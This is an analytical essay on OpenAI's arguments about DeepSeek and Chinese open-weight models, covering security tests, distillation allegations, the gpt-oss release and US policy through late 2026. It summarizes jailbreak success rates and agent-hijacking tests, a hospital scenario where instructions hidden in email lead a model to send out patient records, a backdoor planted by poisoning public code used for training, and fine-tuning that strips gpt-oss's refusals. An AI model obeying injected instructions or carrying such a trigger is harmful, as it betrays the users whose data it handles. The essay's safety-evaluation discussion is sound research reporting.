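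Lehane's claims about Chinese law were better supported. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. DeepSeek may therefore be unable to refuse a request for user data. The Internet Governance Project replied that Chinese-owned apps and equipment have played no part in any major breach of US national security blamed on China. This is a reason to doubt the size of the danger, but the legal power still exists. Lehane's statement that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models is defensible, but his next sentence called the company "state-controlled", which presents that possibility as a current fact.

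Lehane also wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud, and tied this to the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property. In the test he linked, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400. They then ran a program that searches for ways past a model's refusals, and it succeeded with R1 on all 50. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* give success rates for American models.

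| Model | Developer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% |
| GPT-4o (probably) | OpenAI | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% |

TechRadar printed the third name as "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist, and readers' comments under Cisco's article suggest it was GPT-4o. R1 was clearly less safe than o1, but Meta's model resisted only two more of the 50 requests than R1. American models differ so much that the developer's country explains little. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might be the cause, but did not test this.

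A later government evaluation is stronger evidence that DeepSeek's models are insecure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also built agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey as those running on the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The department was hardly neutral, since the Commerce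 Secretary used the results to announce that "American AI dominates", but gaps this large are difficult to attribute to bias. None of these findings concerns who owns or funds DeepSeek.

### A hospital that uses DeepSeek

The Internet Governance Project made a more useful objection, that OpenAI had confused DeepSeek's downloadable model with its app, which DeepSeek runs from China. If hospital staff paste patients' records into the app to summarize them, the text goes to a company subject to Chinese law. DeepSeek could keep the text, train on it or hand it over to the Chinese government, and could change the model without the hospital noticing.

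If the hospital instead downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, the records stay there as long as its technicians block the servers from sending data out. DeepSeek cannot read the records, alter the model or cut off access. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which CAISI ran the weights of a later DeepSeek model on cloud processors it chose.

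Other risks come with the weights, so the hospital's copy would still repeat official narratives and be easy to jailbreak. If the hospital let it read incoming email and act on it, a criminal could hide instructions in a message and get the model to send out patients' records, even if the Chinese government had no access to them.

The weights could also contain a back door, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Mahmood describes a Western researcher who planted manipulated text in public code repositories. DeepSeek later collected the text for training, and the researcher could use the trigger to bypass R1's safeguards. He needed no help from DeepSeek or any government, so an American model could have the same problem. But back doors are hard to find, and a hospital could not rule one out by running the model on its own computers.

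Lehane's argument about privacy therefore applies only to the app, while his argument about manipulation applies to both the app and the downloaded weights. An operator in a Tier I country can run the weights without sending any user data to China, so privacy is a poor reason for his proposed ban on the model in data centers there, and security is a better one.

### What the Trump administration adopted

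The administration's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, took up part of OpenAI's agenda. The plan (text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) recommended limiting federal AI funding for states whose regulations might make that funding less effective, but said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". This was much weaker than the preemption OpenAI wanted, which would have required an act of Congress. The plan encouraged open-weight models but let each developer decide what to release. OpenAI had also proposed that the government test foreign models for back doors and "malign influence", perhaps through a reworked AI Safety Institute. That institute became CAISI, which the plan directed to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and CCP talking points. The plan did not address copyright.

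The administration rejected OpenAI's approach to exports. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the Biden-era rule, including the three tiers OpenAI had wanted to revise. At the end of 2025 President Trump moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were about 18 months behind the company's best, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had asked the government to keep strict controls on China and suggested extending them to more kinds of chips.

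### The distillation letter of February 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories by distilling their models. In an article carried by the Taipei Times, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's internal review suggested accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Bloomberg also reported that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and that networks of unauthorized resellers helped people evade OpenAI's controls.

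OpenAI reported similar activity by Chinese developers other than DeepSeek and by some university laboratories, according to Mahmood, who quotes the letter. Some no longer only collected answers from OpenAI's models, but also used the models to filter training data and stand in for human raters. OpenAI warned that copied models often lose the original's safeguards, including those on biology and chemistry. It asked the government to work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses", a more modest request than its 2025 proposals. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, responded by calling distillation part of a Chinese playbook of "steal, copy, and kill".

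Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's internal review, but Google and Anthropic have reported similar campaigns. Anthropic gave the most detailed account, attributing more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, including more than 13 million to MiniMax. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) judged the evidence strong that Chinese companies distill American models. She left OpenAI's board in 2023 after it tried to remove Altman, so she has no obvious reason to take the company's side.

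The evidence that DeepSeek built R1 in this way is weaker. The House committee judged it "highly likely" in April 2025, and Mahmood argues that independent reporting corroborates this. But one of the two articles he cites, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025), reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said OpenAI had the evidence, which is OpenAI's allegation at second hand. Mahmood also notes that V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This could be a sign of distillation, but V3 could also have learned it from ChatGPT conversations posted online.

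DeepSeek denied the charge in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 and in its replies to the journal's reviewers. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained some text generated by those models. It has also published its method, which RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* outlines. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. For R1, it began with worked examples, applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, trained the model on the best of its own answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

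R1-Zero is good evidence that DeepSeek could get a model to reason without copying another model's reasoning. Copied outputs could more easily have entered R1 through the worked examples it was trained on, and Mahmood estimates that DeepSeek's first distillation efforts yielded a few thousand samples. But OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it through the API. It could have collected final answers and summaries, which are less useful for teaching a model to reason.

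Many people found the complaint hypocritical, and Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* made the same criticism. OpenAI trains on other people's copyrighted work without asking and calls it fair use, but objects when others train on its models' outputs. The two positions are legally compatible. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs, and Toner describes adversarial distillation as a breach of contract, which raises different questions from copyright. Using fraudulent accounts makes the breach worse. But OpenAI's position is awkward in principle, because it told the White House that American AI would lose without free access to others' work, and a Chinese developer could make much the same argument about access to OpenAI's work.

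The government sided with OpenAI. On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distill American models on an "industrial scale." He promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. This is close to what OpenAI had requested. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would go further by authorizing sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

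### Has secrecy slowed Chinese developers?

OpenAI had previously given Chinese copying as one reason it could not release open models, according to Fortune (2025). Yet four months after OpenAI launched o1, keeping its weights and methods private, DeepSeek released a comparable model with its weights and an explanation of how the company made it.

OpenAI's secrecy gained the company a few months at most if DeepSeek worked out the method largely by itself. If DeepSeek relied on distillation, it got around the secrecy by training on the outputs of a product OpenAI sells. Either way, competitors had already learned from the launch of o1 that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense, and OpenAI could not have kept that secret while selling the product.

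Later comparisons also put the gap at several months. Mahmood cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. NIST's CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, the model had appeared to be only about two months behind.

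Mahmood argues that distillation would naturally produce such a steady lag and that independent innovation would not. But a persistent chip shortage could also produce it, as could the time followers need to copy an idea once it is public. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and warns against assuming that they only steal. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that a developer who has collected a stronger model's answers still has "A TON of work" to do, including filtering data and long rounds of reinforcement learning.

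Methods also leak in older ways. According to Toner, an algorithmic secret may be a sentence or two long, and researchers take such secrets with them when they change employers. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about its technology.

Secrecy may still have had an effect. Without it, DeepSeek might have matched o1 in weeks. Leading American developers have withheld most details of their best models throughout the period Epoch AI measured, so there is no comparable period of openness to compare with the seven months.

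## Why did OpenAI release open weights again, and what does it say about Chinese ones?

DeepSeek's success also led Altman to question OpenAI's secrecy. On January 31, 2025, he and five other OpenAI leaders took questions on Reddit. One user asked, "Would you consider releasing some model weights, and publishing some research?", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it, and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority", as AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported.

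The remark was therefore one executive's opinion, with two qualifications. OpenAI acted on the first half of the question, about weights, six months later. It has done less about the second half and still does not publish how it builds its leading models.

### What OpenAI released in August 2025

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, alter and sell them without paying OpenAI. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so each layer contains many small subnetworks ("experts") but uses only a few for each token. A large model built this way takes much less computation to run.

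| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 128, of which 4 are active | 32, of which 4 are active |
| Memory needed | 80 gigabytes (one data-center processor) | 16 gigabytes (a good laptop) |
| OpenAI model with similar scores | o4-mini | o3-mini |

The larger model would take up about 234 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. OpenAI fitted it onto one processor by storing most of the weights in a compressed format, at about four bits each.

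According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model matched or beat o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, at competition programming, general problem solving and tool use, and beat it at competition mathematics and health questions. OpenAI also wrote that both models outperform open models of similar size at reasoning, but the post compared their scores only with those of OpenAI's own models. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) reported that the company declined to test the gpt-oss models against DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen and left that to others.

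Along with the weights, OpenAI published the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and code for running the models. It did not release the training data, the training code or the base models, the versions from before OpenAI trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The models are therefore open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense, although the "oss" in their name usually stands for open-source software.

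OpenAI gave away little that a competitor could use against its best products. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out before the release that the architecture used only publicly known components, and thought this was deliberate. Aleksa Gordic, formerly of Google DeepMind, told Goldman that OpenAI had done the best it could with the opposing aims of being useful to the public and protecting its business. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the models with its most advanced techniques, including some informed by o3, but the weights reveal little about those techniques.

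Users can read the full chain of thought of both gpt-oss models, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's. OpenAI had not trained the reasoning to look acceptable, and it hoped outside researchers would use it to build their own monitoring systems. This partly answers the objection that hiding o1's reasoning shut out safety researchers, though only for models weaker than the ones OpenAI sells. Anyone may also train a model on gpt-oss's reasoning, so OpenAI presumably thought this would do little to harm its competitive position.

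### The safety test

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a released model refuses dangerous requests, but an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore attacked the larger gpt-oss model before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker would have technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

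First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model lost little of its general ability. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.

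They compared the results with OpenAI's risk scale, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so they used o3 for comparison.

The training raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's internal tests, and below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. The model does not look far below "High", since OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, as reaching that level in biology. The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks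 without hints, mostly because it used its time or tools badly or stopped too soon.

Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. They compared its biology scores with those of DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The maliciously trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four. But on most tests one of the others scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without the extra training, and the researchers concluded that the added risk was small.

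This comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the three rivals the same malicious training. The tests could also make the model look safer than it was. OpenAI used small training sets and simple tools, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model. It also ran most of the tests itself, though three outside expert groups reviewed the method and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

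Even so, this is much better evidence than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, though it is about a fairly weak model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models would reach the "High" level if progress continued, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning. They also warned that if each release is judged only against the models already available, a series of developers could together reach a dangerous level in small steps.

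The three open models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss were all Chinese. By releasing them, Chinese developers had given OpenAI a safety argument for releasing gpt-oss, because another open model adds less danger when attackers can already download others.

### Demand from developers, or Chinese competition?

OpenAI's launch post mentioned research, lower costs for small organizations and emerging markets, and "democratic AI rails". At the press briefing, the company said the models were an effort to give users what they wanted. Altman spoke more directly about China later that month, telling reporters that without such a release the world was going to "be mostly built on Chinese open source models" (CNBC report, reproduced by Newsio, 2025, and also quoted by NDTV). He said this reason "wasn't the only one, but that loomed large."

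Demand and Chinese competition are hard to separate, because developers who wanted strong open weights were getting them from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The timing suggests that competition mattered a good deal, as OpenAI had gone six years without releasing an open language model and Altman changed his mind within weeks of R1's release. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release the weights, since a developer who starts with gpt-oss may later pay for something better. Its launch post recommended its API to anyone who needed images or built-in tools.

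The release fits less well with the export policy OpenAI had proposed in March 2025, which would have denied China access to American AI systems. The Apache license doesn't exclude any country, so developers in China may use gpt-oss. OpenAI could reply that Chinese developers already had models about as good.

OpenAI does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss-120b. Its list of releases from September 22 to November 4, 2026 includes several versions of GPT-6 but describes none as open-weight. In August 2026, the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate its own chip, according to *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. This evidence is indirect, but if OpenAI were still very concerned about a world built on Chinese AI, one might have expected an update within a year.

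### Kimi K3 and the posts of Dean Ball

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. In blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. It cost roughly 40 percent less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, called this "concerning" but blamed American regulation, not open weights.

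Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that open-weight models slow AI development. Before joining the company, he had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged such models. "Open-weight models are inherently decelerationist," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by cloudmagazin (2026). He reasoned that open models spread existing AI about as fast as closed ones do, but discourage investment in better ones. A company that spends billions on a better model needs to earn the money back, and if a free model soon matches it, customers stop paying and investors stop funding the next one.

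The argument is coherent, and it applies to American open models as much as to Chinese ones. But its prediction had not come true eighteen months after R1, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing stronger models and were both planning to sell shares to the public. Ball could reply that free models had only just come this close.

He also thought China intended the state to supply AI as a public good, and he called such a world a "dystopian hellscape". Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) attributed that phrase to an unnamed OpenAI executive. He predicted that the administration would settle on making Chinese models legally risky to use, which he called "their best strategy".

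Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies, such as Ball's new employer, from competition. Ball then clarified that he did not think "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" was a good idea. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called him the industry's "supreme village idiot" anyway. Ball and OpenAI did not immediately comment for Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), and we would not treat his posts as company policy.

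OpenAI's own statement was more favorable to open models. "Advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness," a spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The spokesperson said the advances showed that the country needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, managing their risks and getting the strongest tools to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI did not say how open models would fit into it. A rule that American companies may use only models that pass a test could be harmless to open models or exclude most of them, so the statement commits OpenAI to very little.

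### The open letter and the report of private lobbying

By then the administration was considering restrictions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban. The next day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open weights. The longer list of signers that Microsoft published included OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies and described OpenAI as a later signer.

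Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and argues that closed models are not inherently safe because they can also fail or be compromised by attackers. It defends distillation in general but accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. OpenAI could agree with that position without withdrawing its complaint about DeepSeek.

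The letter never mentions China. A company could sign it and still want limits on Chinese models in particular, although such limits would be hard to reconcile with the letter's praise of competition.

According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Another Decoder article, *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, adds that the two companies cited national security. In the reply that The Decoder relays, OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models had a role to play and repeated its point about a national framework, but neither confirmed nor denied the lobbying.

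The Times based its wider story on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. It is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but that is a weak reason to think it invented the lobbying. The meaning of "restrict" is less clear. OpenAI had openly asked for action against distillation since February, and an official might describe that as lobbying against Chinese models. A request for an outright ban would be much harder to reconcile with the letter.

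OpenAI also had a sincere reason to sign. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that the company feared the government would decide which models could be sold. In June the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. But Forlini doubted the high-minded arguments on every side, since nearly everyone stood to gain from the position they took.

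Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on July 27 that he opposed banning open models. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against distillation, and stronger safety tests for both open and closed models. He also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". The two companies took similar public positions on policy, but OpenAI endorsed all of the letter's arguments, including this one.

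### What Washington decided

Officials had discussed sanctioning Chinese makers of open models, putting them on a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. After protests from Silicon Valley, the White House backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the White House had neither blacklisted these developers nor banned their models from general commercial use.

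The US government did restrict its own use of Chinese open-weight models. On October 19 the Department of Homeland Security made public a late-July order telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek (dates from TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*). The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek (Associated Press, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026). The department's reasons included servers in China and the chance that Beijing could obtain sensitive data (Chan, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, 2026). These reasons apply more to DeepSeek's app than to American products that run its weights on American servers.

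In October, Congress was still considering two further proposals. Zhou describes a House bill that would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and a section of the Senate's defense bill that names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The Senate section also covers models substantially derived from those developers' models by fine-tuning or distillation.

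On November 16 the Commerce Department introduced a chip rule that requires overseas data centers serving companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule could slow the training of the next Kimi model, but it does not affect weights that Americans have already downloaded.

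Four days later, a joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. It attributed much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, as OpenAI had argued. But it found that no American open-weight model could match the Chinese ones on both price and performance. OpenAI had released gpt-oss fifteen months earlier, partly to keep the world from building on Chinese models. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The startup Reflection AI had released one candidate in early October, an open-weight model called Beam with more than four times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b.
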